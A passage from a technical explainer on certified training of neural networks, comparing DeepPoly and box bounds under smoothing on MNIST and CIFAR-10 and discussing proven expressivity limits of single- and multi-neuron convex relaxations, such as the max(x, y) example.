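| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly did better than boxes in all four cases. But ordinary box training still gave the best results for the two larger perturbations, so smoothing resolves the paradox only for small ones.

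A form of smoothing that needs less computation reached 72.64% ordinary and 59.34% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using a network with 1.25 million weights. MTL-IBP reached 70.60% and 56.36% on the same network. Balauca and colleagues could not apply this smoothing to the standard seven-layer network, which has about 17 million weights, because computing DeepPoly bounds takes too long. MTL-IBP on that larger network still does much better, at 79.87% and 64.54% in Kaulen and colleagues' tests.

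### Limits of tighter bounds

Better optimisation would not remove every limit. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions have a network whose bounds are exact for every box of inputs, with no tolerance δ. Among piecewise-linear functions of one input, boxes can achieve this for every monotonic function but not for every convex one. They fail for the absolute value, because it gives the same output for x and −x. DeepPoly can be exact for all of these convex functions, including the absolute value.

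With two inputs, even max(x, y) defeats every method that bounds each neuron separately. The usual way to compute it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y). If x and y range over [0, 1], the true output range is also [0, 1], but box analysis gives [0, 2]. The tightest linear upper bound on the ReLU is 0.5·(x − y) + 0.5, so the bound on the output is 0.5·x + 0.5·y + 0.5, which still reaches 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for the same function completely avoids this imprecision.

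Joint bounds on several neurons, as in *PRIMA*, are more powerful. With a single hidden layer, they can be exact for every piecewise-linear function of one input. However, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they too can't be exact for every network. They can be made exact by adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, or by dividing the input set into convex pieces and bounding each one separately.
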